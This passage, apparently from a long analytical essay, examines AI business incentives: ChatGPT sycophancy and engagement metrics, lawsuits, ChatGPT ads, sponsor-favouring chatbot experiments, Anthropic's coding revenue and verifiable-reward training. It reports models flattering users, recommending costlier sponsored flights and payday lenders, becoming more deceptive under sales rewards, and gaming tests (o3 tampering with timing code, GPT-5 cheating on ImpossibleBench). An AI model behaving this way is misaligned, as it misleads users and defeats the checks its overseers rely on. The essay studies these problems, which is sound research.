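In the live chats, the 25% increase was about one point on a seven-point scale, and the 10% decrease was about half a point. In letters to the other person in the conflict, 75% of participants apologized or admitted fault after critical answers, compared with 50% after sycophantic ones. Yet people rated the sycophantic answers 9% to 15% higher in quality and trusted the adviser more. In the first experiment and the live chats, they were also 13% more likely to say they would use it again. Telling people the answer came from an AI lowered their opinion of it but didn't make them less susceptible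 to sycophancy.

These results support the mechanism behind HH, because a company that compares models by users' choices or return visits will tend to pick the sycophantic one.

The experiments probably overstate how much damage flattery does on its own, because they had no neutral adviser for comparison. In the live chats, the researchers told one version of GPT-4o to treat the user's behavior as justified and the other to treat it as unjustified, according to a preprint of the same study by Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025). Part of the difference may therefore come from the second version's criticism, which could also have persuaded some people to apologize when they had done nothing wrong. The researchers tried neutral answers but found that people often took them as approval. The researchers also measured intentions right after the conversation, not whether anyone later apologized.

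The GPT-4o version in the comparison was sycophantic even though it dates from November 2024, before HH and GG. Open-weight models from Meta, Mistral, DeepSeek and Qwen were sycophantic too. OpenAI's thumbs-up signal can't be responsible for the sycophancy in any of these models. Earlier research by Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, found that models trained to predict human preferences sometimes scored a well-written sycophantic answer above a correct one. Ratings from paid annotators, as this research cited by Georgetown Law shows, can evidently encourage sycophancy as well, so user clicks probably amplified a tendency that GPT-4o already had.

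### What feedback gets right

Users' opinions are still useful for judging an assistant. OpenAI notes that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. A user knows better than any annotator whether a recipe worked or a letter expressed what they meant. A company that ignored clicks and relied on its own experts might build a model that those experts admired but most users found annoying.

The reaction to GPT-5 shows that some people sincerely wanted the warmer model. OpenAI described GPT-5 as less effusively agreeable than GPT-4o, and researchers at Stanford University and the advocacy group Common Sense Media found it better at detecting mental health problems. But many users complained that it was cold, and Altman brought GPT-4o back for paying subscribers. One user told him that the strong bonds people had formed with GPT-4o were a sign of its success. It is hard to dismiss that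 user's view of what is good for them, but someone who had become dependent on a chatbot would be expected to say the same thing, so the protests don't settle whether the warmth had helped the people who missed it.

After April, OpenAI added sycophancy to the tests a model must pass before release, and committed to blocking a release over bad behavior even when the A/B tests look good. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the episode, it also promised to give much more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. That should help if people tire of flattery, as they tired of the warm chatbots in the trial by Kirk and colleagues. It would help less with users who become attached, because they may remain satisfied for months.

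OpenAI also denies that it tries to maximize attention. *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) states that the aim is to help users do what they came for and then get back to their lives, rather than to maximize time spent or clicks. But it adds that the company pays attention to whether people return each day, week or month, which it treats as a sign that ChatGPT is useful. HH reportedly did well on this measure. Return visits don't distinguish people who get good help with their work from people whom ChatGPT has convinced that they are prophets, because both will come back.

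In late 2024, researchers from OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had 981 people use ChatGPT daily for a month. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that those who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Lonely or troubled people may have used it more, so the result doesn't prove that heavy use was harmful. But it does mean that OpenAI can't assume its most frequent users are the ones it helps most.

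### The return of user signals

By October 2025, OpenAI was worried about growth. Four employees told the Times that Turley had declared a "Code Orange", warning staff that the safer chatbot wasn't connecting with users. His message linked to a memo whose goals included increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

In early December, after Google's Gemini 3 overtook OpenAI's models on LM Arena, Altman declared a "code red". In a memo, he told employees to pause side projects such as the video generator Sora for eight weeks and concentrate on ChatGPT. He also postponed plans for advertising, as Search Engine Land's *OpenAI hits pause on ChatGPT ads as CEO declares a ‘code red’* reports. The first priority was to improve the model through "better use of user signals", and Altman gave the top place on LM Arena as an example of the intended result.

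The memo is evidence for both the capital claim and the training claim. According to Schechner and colleagues' article in Low's reprint, product and finance executives had wanted more resources for ChatGPT, while researchers prioritized reasoning models that did less for ordinary users. Altman moved people toward ChatGPT, whose success OpenAI could track daily on a dashboard. But the shift was meant to be temporary, and OpenAI, with up to $1.4 trillion in computing commitments, had an obvious reason to defend its main source of revenue. An OpenAI spokeswoman said there was no conflict between the two goals.

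OpenAI withdrew HH even though users had come back to it more often, which counts against the idea that the company will accept any behavior that increases use. Dropping the signals would have been stronger evidence against the training claim, but OpenAI kept them. Altman believed the company had dealt with the worst effects and could now have the benefits. OpenAI said it had adjusted its training to keep user feedback from gaining too much influence, and that it balances feedback with expert review and safety checks.

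Outsiders have little evidence for judging that confidence. Georgetown Law noted in July 2025 that OpenAI had published no technical details of its fixes and had not arranged independent verification. Cheng and colleagues published their comparison in March 2026 but ran the tests between March and August 2025. The newest OpenAI model they tested, GPT-5, came out before the December memo. Their results therefore can't show whether the OpenAI models that had replaced GPT-5 by late 2026 flatter people more or less than it did.

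### The lawsuits

Courts may examine OpenAI's training more closely than researchers have been able to. Families began suing the company in 2025. On June 12, 2026, the attorney general of New York, on behalf of 42 states, served OpenAI with a subpoena for records on advertising and on how the company keeps users engaged, according to Harvey (2026), in *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing*. OpenAI told Fortune (2026) that it would respond constructively. Florida had sued the company earlier that month. According to Shanley, in *Florida sues Open AI, Sam Altman*, the state argues that OpenAI built ChatGPT to act as a friend or even a romantic partner to increase engagement and subscription revenue.

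Eight more states sued on October 14: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) explains that the states filed separately but coordinated their cases and share the same lawyers. They mainly accuse OpenAI of presenting its products as safe when they were harmful, especially to children. The alleged harms include encouraging delusions, giving dangerous medical advice and failing to discourage suicide or violence. The states also accuse OpenAI of collecting children's data without proper consent.

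The cases present engagement as OpenAI's motive. The states cite the sycophancy of some models and their imitation of human emotion as evidence that OpenAI was trying to manipulate users into using ChatGPT more and depending on it. Some private plaintiffs go further. Tech Justice Law's *Kristie Alice Carrier v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), filed over a suicide, alleges that OpenAI deliberately designed GPT-4o to be sycophantic to keep users hooked. The advocacy group and its partners had already filed a dozen cases when they filed four more on the same day as the states.

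No court has ruled on these allegations. In a statement quoted in *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), OpenAI said that it had built industry-leading protections for young users, including parental controls and reminders to take breaks, and that no system could be perfect. It also says that experts haven't established how much chatbots contribute to mental illness, or whether the people affected would have become ill anyway.

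The published evidence suggests that OpenAI was careless. Employees had warned about relying too much on user signals, and OpenAI released HH without testing for sycophancy, a problem it had already discussed. Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research at OpenAI, told the Times that training chatbots to keep people coming back was risky and that some of the harm "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen". The evidence doesn't support the claim that OpenAI wanted a sycophantic model, since its own rules forbade sycophancy and it withdrew HH within days. OpenAI's messages about HH and the results of its A/B tests would show how clearly staff had described the problem and how much the increase in return visits influenced the decision to release it.

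## Advertising in ChatGPT

Until February 2026, a longer ChatGPT conversation earned OpenAI money only if it helped persuade someone to subscribe or renew. OpenAI now earns advertising revenue directly from some of that extra use.

### From a pause to a $2 billion business

Altman's December 2025 memo on user signals also postponed advertising. About six weeks later, OpenAI announced its plans for ads in *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026), and on February 9 it began showing them in the United States.

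OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) says ads appear for logged-in adults who use the free version or Go, which costs $8 a month. More expensive plans have no ads, and free users can turn them off if they accept fewer messages a day. OpenAI puts a labeled ad below the answer and chooses it based on the topic of the conversation, the user's past chats and the ads they have responded to before. Someone asking for recipes might see an ad for a meal kit. OpenAI keeps ads away from health, mental health and politics, and from users it believes are under 18.

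Advertisers first paid for every thousand views. *New ways to buy ChatGPT ads* (2026) describes how OpenAI let them pay per click instead in May and gave small businesses a way to buy ads themselves. OpenAI had also begun offering a pixel, a piece of code on the advertiser's website that reports purchases and sign-ups. By the end of August, about six months after OpenAI began selling ads by the view, most campaigns paid per click or used bidding that aims at an outcome such as a sale, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026).

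The annualized revenue figures below project a recent period over a full year. The first is from *Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026), the second is from OpenAI, and the last two are from OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, as reported in EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026).

| Time in 2026 | Annualized ad revenue |
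|---|---|
| Within six weeks of the launch | About $100 million |
| End of August | $1 billion |
| Before the holiday shopping season | $2 billion |
| After Cyber Monday, November 30 | $3 billion |

*OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026) reports that OpenAI's total annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, no higher than two months earlier. Ads therefore supplied about 4% of revenue at their pre-holiday pace, or 6% at their Cyber Monday pace, which may not last.

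That share could grow a lot. ChatGPT has more than a billion weekly users, so $2 billion a year is less than $2 per user. Meta earns about $66 a year in advertising per daily user. Daily users are worth more than weekly ones, but if ChatGPT earned a third as much per weekly user, ads would bring in about $22 billion a year.

It is less clear how well the ads work. MediaPost's *ChatGPT Ads Reaches $1B* (2026) reports that advertising agencies complained in August that they saw no results from them. OpenAI cites an online shop that earned three times what it spent on ads, and a partner that found more than 80% of the traffic from ChatGPT ads came from new customers. The second figure is more reassuring, because sales credited to ads can include purchases people would have made anyway. Advertisers are at least willing to try the ads. The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries*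 reports more than 100,000 advertisers, up from 20,000 in late August.

### What an extra question is worth

Ads can change which improvements a company finds profitable, even if they supply little of its revenue. Suppose a chatbot has 10 million subscribers, who each pay $200 and ask 2,000 questions a year, and 100 million free users, who each ask 500. Each question costs 0.1 cents to answer, and ads shown to free users bring in 0.4 cents per question. The company earns $2 billion a year from subscriptions and $200 million from ads.

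Its engineers propose two changes. The first would make answers more complete, so everyone needs to ask 10% fewer questions and the number of subscribers rises by 1%. The second would end each answer with an offer to say more, so everyone asks 10% more questions and the number of subscribers stays the same.

| Change over a year | More complete answers | Offers to say more |
|---|---|---|
| Subscription revenue | +$20 million | No change |
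| Computing costs | −$7 million | +$7 million |
| Ad revenue | −$20 million | +$20 million |
| Profit if the company shows no ads | +$27 million | −$7 million |
| Profit if it shows ads | +$7 million | +$13 million |

More complete answers are clearly the better choice without ads, but when ads are included, the offers to say more earn almost twice as much. The ranking changes once ad revenue passes $170 million, or about 8% of the total. But if complete answers raised subscriptions by 2% instead of 1%, they would be the better choice with or without ads.

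When advertisers pay per click, OpenAI's ad revenue depends more on what people ask about than on how many questions they ask. Someone choosing a vacuum cleaner may click on an ad, while someone who talks about a divorce for two hours probably won't, and may not see any. ChatGPT's ads therefore give OpenAI less reason to prolong conversations than a feed's ads give Meta to prolong scrolling. They give it more reason to turn conversations toward shopping and to make ChatGPT the place people go whenever they want to buy something.

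A company that relies on subscriptions also wants people to come back. The five companion apps that manipulated users when they said goodbye sold premium extras, and HH, which reportedly raised return visits, was released nine months before ChatGPT had ads. A company that gave up ads would no longer earn money from each extra question, but it would still benefit from making users feel that they can't do without the product.

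### Who gains from ad-funded platforms

Ads may also harm users by influencing what they buy. *Online Business Models, Digital Ads, and User Welfare* (Acemoglu, Huttenlocher and colleagues, 2025) models a platform whose ads both inform and mislead. An ad gives each user an impression of whether a product suits them. Sophisticated users know how often this impression is wrong, while naive users underestimate how often it is wrong.

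A simplified example shows why that matters. A gadget is worth $40 to the 20% of people it suits and nothing to everyone else. The ad appeals to everyone the gadget suits and to a quarter of the others, so out of 100 people, it appeals to 20 who would benefit and 20 who wouldn't. A sophisticated user who likes the ad will pay at most $20, but a naive one who fully trusts it will pay $40. If more than half of the users are naive and the gadget costs almost nothing to make, the seller earns the most by charging $40. Naive buyers then pay twice what the gadget is worth to them on average.

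In the full model, the platform profits from such buyers by showing them many ads, and they are worse off than if the platform didn't exist. Sophisticated users lose too, because naive users' demand raises the price of the product. If the platform can offer two plans, it tends to sell subscriptions to sophisticated users and show ads to naive ones, which reduces welfare further. Competition between platforms doesn't fully solve the problem. Acemoglu and colleagues don't recommend banning ads, since ads also carry useful information, but they find that taxing ads could help.

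ChatGPT offers a similar pair of plans. Many of its free users may be unable to pay, so the similarity doesn't show that they are naive.

*Social media advertising loads as prices* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues, 2026) reports a field experiment that gives a more favorable picture of ads. In it, 1,810 American Facebook users installed a browser extension. For some users, the extension removed 82% of the ads, and their time on Facebook rose by only 6% in six weeks. For others, it replaced their ads with ones meant for other people. These users clicked on fewer ads and in the long run spent 13% less time on Facebook, so well-chosen ads apparently made the site more appealing. In a simulation based on these results, a subscription-funded Facebook earned about the same profit as the ad-funded version but left consumers worse off, because people are much more sensitive to a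 fee than to ads.

Neither study settles whether ads would make a chatbot worse. Acemoglu and colleagues assume each user spends a fixed amount of time on the platform, so the harm in their model doesn't come from engagement optimization. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues hold the quality of content constant, so their simulation leaves out any effect of advertising on what the platform shows. That omission is more serious for a chatbot, because its developer can change the content of every answer through training.

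### What OpenAI has promised

OpenAI says it optimizes ChatGPT's answers for helpfulness and promises that ads don't influence them, a principle it calls "answer independence". It also says, "We do not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT."

*LLM Advertisement based on Neuron Auctions* (2026) proposes an auction in which brands would bid for interventions in the model that make its answers feature them more prominently. The auction would discourage interventions that made the answers much worse. OpenAI couldn't adopt this design and keep its promise of answer independence, which rules out selling a place in the answer.

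OpenAI's promise of answer independence is less clear about how the company chooses between versions of a model. Suppose two versions are equally honest, but one mentions products more often, and its users click on more ads. If ad revenue counts in the A/B test, that version may win even though no advertiser has paid for an answer. A strict reading of the promise would rule this out, but OpenAI's published principles don't specify which metrics it may use to choose a release.

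The policy on time spent rules out rewarding a model for keeping people in a conversation, but OpenAI can still look at the number of questions, clicks on ads and return visits. HH could have passed a test that didn't measure time spent.

OpenAI may also change where the ads appear. In January it described ads that users could ask questions before buying, and in August it said it would explore "more native" ways for businesses to reach people in ChatGPT. If a sponsored assistant answers questions in the same window as ChatGPT, users may forget which one is advising them.

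Researchers could check part of the promise by asking the same questions from free accounts with ads on and with ads off. If ChatGPT praised advertisers more often with ads on, the ads would be influencing the answers. But this comparison couldn't detect any influence through training, because both sets of accounts would use the same model. OpenAI says ads have had no impact on its measures of consumer trust. It hasn't published the figures with that statement or explained what the measures are.

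### When a chatbot works for a sponsor

The separation of ads from answers matters because chatbots can be very persuasive. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, asked 2,012 people to choose an e-book to receive, using either a search page or a chatbot running on one of five leading models. A fifth of the books, picked at random, were sponsored, so people choosing blindly would take a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

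| How participants shopped | Chose a sponsored book |
|---|---|
| Search page with sponsored books near the top | 22.4% |
| Chatbot that listed sponsored books first but described them neutrally | 26.8% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade | 61.2% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade and hide it | 40.7% |

The difference between the search page and the neutral chatbot was not statistically significant, and neither was the effect of the labels. These results support OpenAI's decision to keep ads out of the answers and suggest that labels would be a poor substitute for doing so. When the chatbot hid that it was promoting books, fewer than one in ten participants could tell which ones.

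The experiment doesn't show that people ended up with books they didn't want. The researchers chose the sponsored books at random, so those books were no worse than the others. People who had used a persuasive chatbot were about as likely as other participants to keep their book when offered a dollar for it.

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, tested a case in which the sponsored product was a worse deal. They told 23 language models to act as a travel assistant and suggested, but did not require, that they favor certain airlines. When a user asked for a flight, the model could recommend a cheap one or a sponsored one that cost nearly twice as much. Eighteen models recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. The rate was 83% for Grok 4.1 Fast, 50% for GPT-5.1 and 28% for Claude 4.5 Opus. On average, models recommended it to 64% of users who seemed well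 off and 49% of those who seemed poor.

Maier and colleagues repeated the experiments with ten open-weight models and two older OpenAI models. The open-weight models recommended the sponsored flight 46.9% of the time, but only 1.0% of the time when the user first asked for a neutral comparison table. Most people won't know to ask for one, and some sponsors can do more damage than an expensive airline. In all 200 trials, both OpenAI models promoted sponsored payday lenders, which make short-term loans at very high interest, to a user who described being in financial distress.

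These models were following their operators' suggestions, so the results show that ordinary training for helpfulness often fails to protect users once an operator prefers a sponsor. They are not evidence that ad revenue trained the models to favor sponsors, and OpenAI says that ChatGPT's ads don't work this way. Meta's planned fee on purchases made through Muse is closer to the experiment, because Meta would have a similar conflict of interest if some businesses paid higher fees than others.

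### Training on clicks and sales

Meta has already trained a language model on ad results, though only to write ads. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov et al., 2025) describes AdLlama, which suggests new wordings for an advertiser's text. Meta collected past ads that differed only in their text and marked the version with more clicks per view as better. A reward model learned from these pairs, as Meta's chat characters learned from annotators' choices. AdLlama was then trained with reinforcement learning to write text that the reward model scored highly.

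In a ten-week A/B test in 2024 with almost 35,000 American advertisers, those given AdLlama got 6.7% more clicks per view than those given a model that only imitated good ads. Advertisers could edit or ignore the suggestions, but those with AdLlama created 18.5% more variations of their ads, which suggests that they liked its suggestions.

Jiang and colleagues explain that their true goal was purchases, but they trained the model on clicks because purchases are rare, which makes the purchase rate a much noisier measure. The model therefore learned from the outcome that was easier to measure. Training on clicks may be harmless if clicks and purchases rise together, but an ad that promises too much can attract clicks from people who leave as soon as they see the product.

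In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) looked for this kind of side effect. They trained two small open-weight models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to write sales pitches, campaign messages for political candidates, and social media posts about the news. A model wrote competing versions of each message, and GPT-4o-mini, playing 20 different people, chose between them. El and Zou then trained the model to imitate the winners. In a second method, they also trained it to predict what the audience had thought of each version. GPT-4o checked the messages for problems. The table gives the results for the second method.

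| Share of messages with the problem | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales pitch misrepresents the product | 0.9% | 1.3% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Campaign message contains disinformation | 5.7% | 7.2% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Campaign message uses populist rhetoric | 26.7% | 29.9% | 23.0% | 25.0% |
| Post contains disinformation | 1.7% | 4.8% | 7.8% | 5.5% |
| Post encourages unsafe behavior | 1.6% | 1.9% | 1.0% | 1.4% |

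Across both methods, problems became more common in 18 of 20 comparisons, even though the models had instructions to stay truthful. The exceptions were Llama's social media posts, which became more popular and more accurate. Most of the increases were small in absolute terms. Llama, for example, wrote about one more misleading sales pitch per 300.

El and Zou call the pattern a bargain, in which a model gains an audience by giving up honesty, but the size of the gain doesn't closely match the loss of honesty. After training, Qwen misrepresented products more often, even though its pitches beat the original model's barely more than half the time. The paper's summary pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but these figures come from two differently trained versions of Llama. Deceptive marketing rose only 5.7% in the version with the 6.3% gain.

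The simulated audience's preferences seem to have been realistic, since real people preferred the trained Llama's pitches to the original's in 56% of 925 comparisons. The experiment is therefore reasonable evidence that rewarding sales can make a model somewhat less honest even when nobody intends it. It applies to ChatGPT only if OpenAI lets ad results influence how it trains the model that writes the answers.

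### Free access and the rivals' choices

OpenAI's main argument for ads is that they fund access for people who can't or won't subscribe. It says the revenue helps keep the free version fast and gives its users better features. Much of ChatGPT's benefit to these people is diffuse, such as a clearer letter to a landlord or help with homework. Ads give the company a measurable return on serving these users. But ChatGPT had a free version long before it had ads, so the realistic alternative to ads is probably a free version with tighter limits or weaker models.

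Anthropic keeps ads out of its chatbot, Claude, and ran commercials attacking chatbot ads during the February 2026 Super Bowl. AIChief reports that Altman called the commercials dishonest and accused Anthropic of making an expensive product for "rich people". He added that ChatGPT has more free users in Texas than Claude has users in the whole country. If so, Anthropic gives up much less by refusing ads than OpenAI would. Anthropic also does especially well in the business market, where customers pay for the product themselves.

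Google, which already had an advertising business to protect, extended ads to AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries in its search results, on desktop in May 2025 and to 11 more countries by that December. PPC Land reported in January 2026 that Google and Microsoft were already earning billions of dollars from ads in AI products. Someone who leaves ChatGPT because of its ads will therefore find ads in several free alternatives too, which weakens the pressure on OpenAI to keep its own few and unobtrusive.

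## Coding agents: a measurable return that is not engagement

Anthropic sells no ads, yet its quarterly revenue grew by more dollars over the past year than Meta's quarterly ad revenue did. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic took in $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier. Meta's quarterly ad revenue rose by about $13 billion over the same year, to $63.1 billion. Much of Anthropic's growth seems to come from coding agents, which are language models that can read a company's code, change it, run it and fix what goes wrong. Anthropic is therefore the most serious counterexample to the view that AI money goes mainly to engagement.

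### Who pays Anthropic, and for what

On October 26, 2026, Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public, and a week later it amended the filing to add third-quarter figures. The figures in the table come from the filing, as reported in Rijo's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* (2026) and in *Anthropic*, a profile by the investment research company Sacra.

| Period | Anthropic's revenue |
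|---|---|
| 2023 | $41 million |
| 2024 | $386 million |
| 2025 | $4.6 billion |
| First quarter of 2026 | $4.7 billion |
| Second quarter of 2026 | $11.6 billion |
| Third quarter of 2026 | $17.0 billion |

In the first nine months of 2026, 79% of this revenue came from metered use and the rest from subscriptions. Anthropic meters use in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. According to Sacra, its Opus 5.5 model costs $4 per million tokens read and $20 per million written. An agent that reads two million tokens and writes 100,000 while fixing a bug therefore costs $10, before any discounts. If a programmer's time costs $100 an hour, the agent pays for itself if it saves the programmer six minutes.

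Most of the revenue comes from large buyers. About 11,900 customers each spent at least $100,000 over 12 months. Together they supplied 74% of revenue, an average of $2.2 million each. The other 40 million or so customers spent an average of about $230 each.

The share from coding is harder to estimate. UK Investor Magazine's *Anthropic raises $30 Billion funding at $380 billion valuation* put annualized revenue from Claude Code, Anthropic's own coding agent, at more than $2.5 billion early in 2026, over twice the level at the start of the year. That figure excludes revenue from companies that buy Claude to run their own coding tools. In Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money*, an analyst estimates that businesses of all kinds supply roughly 80% of Anthropic's revenue. Rijo's (2026) *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says* reports that business users who don't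 write code spend less than $75 a month on average, so programmers probably account for much of the remaining business revenue.

Investors have responded, and in May 2026 Anthropic (2026) announced raising $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion. It has since committed to spend about $895 billion, mostly on computing power, with about half of the total due before 2031. The total is nearly twice the AI commitments Meta has reported, although the two figures may not cover the same kinds of contract.

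Anthropic can also measure the revenue its computing power brings in. Lorica (2026) calculates in *Anthropic's IPO* that each dollar spent on computing, including the training of new models, brought in about 40 cents of revenue in early 2025 and $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026. The figure fell to $1.72 in the third quarter, when Anthropic bought expensive short-term capacity. It made an operating loss of $567 million that quarter, but would have made an operating profit without a $2 billion charge for matching employees' donations. Customers switch quickly to better models, so a successful training run raises sales within months. Lorica notes that models released in the six months before September supplied more than 80% of third-quarter revenue.

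Some of this demand may not last. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* that Anthropic's five largest customers supplied about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of the year. Anthropic estimates that 5% to 7% of its revenue came from customers it later found were breaking its rules.

### OpenAI changes course

In December 2025, Altman told OpenAI's staff to concentrate on ChatGPT and make better use of user signals. Within months, the company was planning to shift toward coding tools and business customers. Calcalist's *Code red*, drawing on Wall Street Journal reporting, describes a meeting where Fidji Simo, OpenAI's head of applications, told employees to treat Anthropic's progress as a wake-up call. She wanted the company to put productivity first, especially for businesses.

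One product that lost ground was Sora, an OpenAI app that combined AI-generated video with features like TikTok's and was the closest thing the company had to a social feed. It reached the top of Apple's rankings after its launch in September 2025, but its popularity faded within months, and OpenAI considered merging the video tools into ChatGPT.

OpenAI had also missed some of its goals. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Misses Its Own User and Sales Goals, WSJ Reports* (2026) says that ChatGPT did not reach a billion weekly users by the end of 2025 and that OpenAI fell short of several monthly sales targets in 2026, after Anthropic gained ground in coding and business sales. Chivers (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly misses key internal revenue*, adds that Google had taken some of OpenAI's consumer market share. It isn't certain that the missed goals caused the shift. Calcalist attributes the shift to Anthropic's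 success and to OpenAI's costs, which far exceeded its revenue.

By August, Anthropic's annualized revenue was reportedly above $65 billion and OpenAI's was $40 billion, although Axios' *Anthropic's revenue run rate reportedly surpasses $65 billion pre-IPO* (2026) warns that the two companies may count revenue differently. OpenAI still pursued consumers and started selling ads in the same months. But even with 900 million weekly users, it decided that it was neglecting a market where attention earns nothing. That decision is hard to explain if engagement is the easiest way to make money from AI.

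### Why coding came first

An analyst on Meta's July 2026 call asked Zuckerberg whether ordinary consumers would ever use AI as heavily as programmers do. He called coding agents the "first real agentic market" and said coding came first partly because programmers will put in the effort to make an unfinished tool work. Coding is also digital and a "closed loop activity", he said, which makes it easier to train a model on. A coding agent can write a program, run it, read the error message and try again in seconds, whereas an agent that negotiates with suppliers has to wait for them to answer.

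AI researcher Jason Wei turned the second reason into a general rule in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's rule* (2025). Some problems, such as sudoku, are much harder to solve than to check. Wei argues that the easier a task is to check, the easier it is to train AI to do it. Five things make checking easy: people agree on what a good answer is, checking one takes seconds, a computer can check many answers at once, the check closely tracks quality, and the check can rank answers by how good they are.

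Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, made a similar argument in *Verifiability* (2025). Training can automate tasks that programmers can't specify in advance, as traditional programming requires, provided a computer can verify the results. The model must be able to start over, make many attempts and get an automatic score for each. Karpathy thinks this explains why AI is improving quickly in mathematics and programming and more slowly in work that depends on judgment or context.

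These conditions resemble the ones that make a feed's returns easy to measure, but a company needs only a computer to test a program, whereas Meta needs millions of people to test a ranking. The company can also repeat its test a million times without affecting anyone.

The ability to check code automatically does more to explain why models became good at coding than why people pay for it. A computer can also check a chess game perfectly, but few businesses would pay for one. Lorica suggests that programmers have been unusually keen customers, and that demand for software grows as it gets cheaper to make. By contrast, a company that can review contracts faster may just need fewer hours of review.

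AI companies also want better coding models because they write a lot of code themselves. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) reads the filing to mean that Anthropic's core plan is to use AI to develop better AI, and that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if the plan fails. A company with that plan would invest in coding even if it could not measure what customers gained.

### Training on a verifiable reward

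A verifiable reward is a training signal that a program can check. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a paper from the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, describes a widely copied way to use such rewards. The method can be applied to coding.

Engineers start with a task that has a built-in check. They might take a bug that programmers once fixed, restore the code to its earlier state, and keep the tests that failed before the fix and passed after it. The model then makes several separate attempts at the task, each in a fresh copy of the code. A program runs the tests and gives each attempt a reward r, which is 1 if every test passes and 0 otherwise. Next, the training system compares each attempt with the others:

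A = (r − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Training makes the steps in attempts with a positive A more likely and those in attempts with a negative A less likely, usually with a limit on how much each update can change the model. The process then repeats with new tasks.

Suppose the model makes eight attempts and two pass. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each successful attempt gets an A of 1.73 and each failure gets −0.58. If all eight pass or all eight fail, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from them. Engineers therefore need tasks that the model solves only some of the time, and harder ones as it improves.

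This training doesn't require anyone to say whether they liked the answer. DeepSeek used simple rules instead of a reward model because a language model can learn to exploit a reward model's mistakes, as Meta's V12 apparently did. Training on rules alone raised the score of DeepSeek's model on a difficult mathematics contest from about 16% to more than 70%.

### Passing tests with the wrong program

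Incorrect programs can also pass every test. Suppose the task is to write a program that says whether a year is a leap year, and the three tests check that 2023 is not one and that 2024 and 2000 are. Leap years are divisible by four, except for century years that aren't divisible by 400. A program that checks only whether the year is divisible by four would pass, and so would one that answers yes to 2000 and 2024 and no to everything else.

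| Year | Correct answer | Divisible by four | List of two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 (tested) | No | No | No |
| 2024 (tested) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 2000 (tested) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 1900 | No | Yes | No |
| 2028 | Yes | Yes | No |

All three programs earn a reward of 1. The second looks like an honest mistake, and adding 1900 to the tests would catch it. The list would pass that test too, because it contains only the answers to the tests. If the model happens to write such a list during training, the reward makes it more likely to do so again.

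METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reported in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) that OpenAI's o3 tried to cheat in about 30% of runs on one set of AI research tasks, for example by tampering with the code that timed its program. The rate was 0.7% on a broader set of tasks. Much of the difference is probably because o3 could see how the scoring worked in the first set.

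*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measured cheating more directly. It used real programming tasks with tests altered to contradict the written instructions, so a model could pass only by ignoring the instructions or tampering with the tests. In one version, GPT-5 passed 76% of the time. Stricter instructions to stop and report the conflict reduced cheating, and hiding the tests nearly eliminated it.

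Both evaluations gave models unusual opportunities to cheat, so the rates don't apply to ordinary work. Companies have also since replaced both models. A more common problem may be code that passes its tests without cheating but isn't good enough to use. In *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR asked maintainers of several software projects to review AI-written changes that had passed a standard benchmark's tests. The maintainers would have rejected about half, sometimes for poor style and sometimes because the change broke other code.

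Training on tests therefore selects for whatever the tests cover. A model gets no reward for care that nobody measures, like the contractor with a punctuality bonus in Holmstrom and Milgrom's example. But this problem is milder than the one with training a chatbot on return visits. Programmers want code that passes good tests, and they can add a test when they find a gap. No similar fix exists for return visits, which don't distinguish satisfied users from dependent ones.

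Charging by the token creates another incentive, since Anthropic earns more when its agents take longer to do the same job. So far, customers' costs seem to have fallen instead. Rijo reports that, according to the filing, Opus 5.5 cut customers' cost per task by about 40% compared with the previous version. Nolan reports that price cuts and discounts also reduced Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters.

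These customers pay for every extra minute of use, unlike people scrolling a free feed, and many can switch to a cheaper model. They can still waste money. In Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026), a consultant describes a client who accidentally spent half a billion dollars on Claude in one month.

### More code and more value

A company that buys coding agents knows what it pays and how much code it gets. It is much less likely to know what the code is worth, and even programmers can misjudge how much time an agent saves them.

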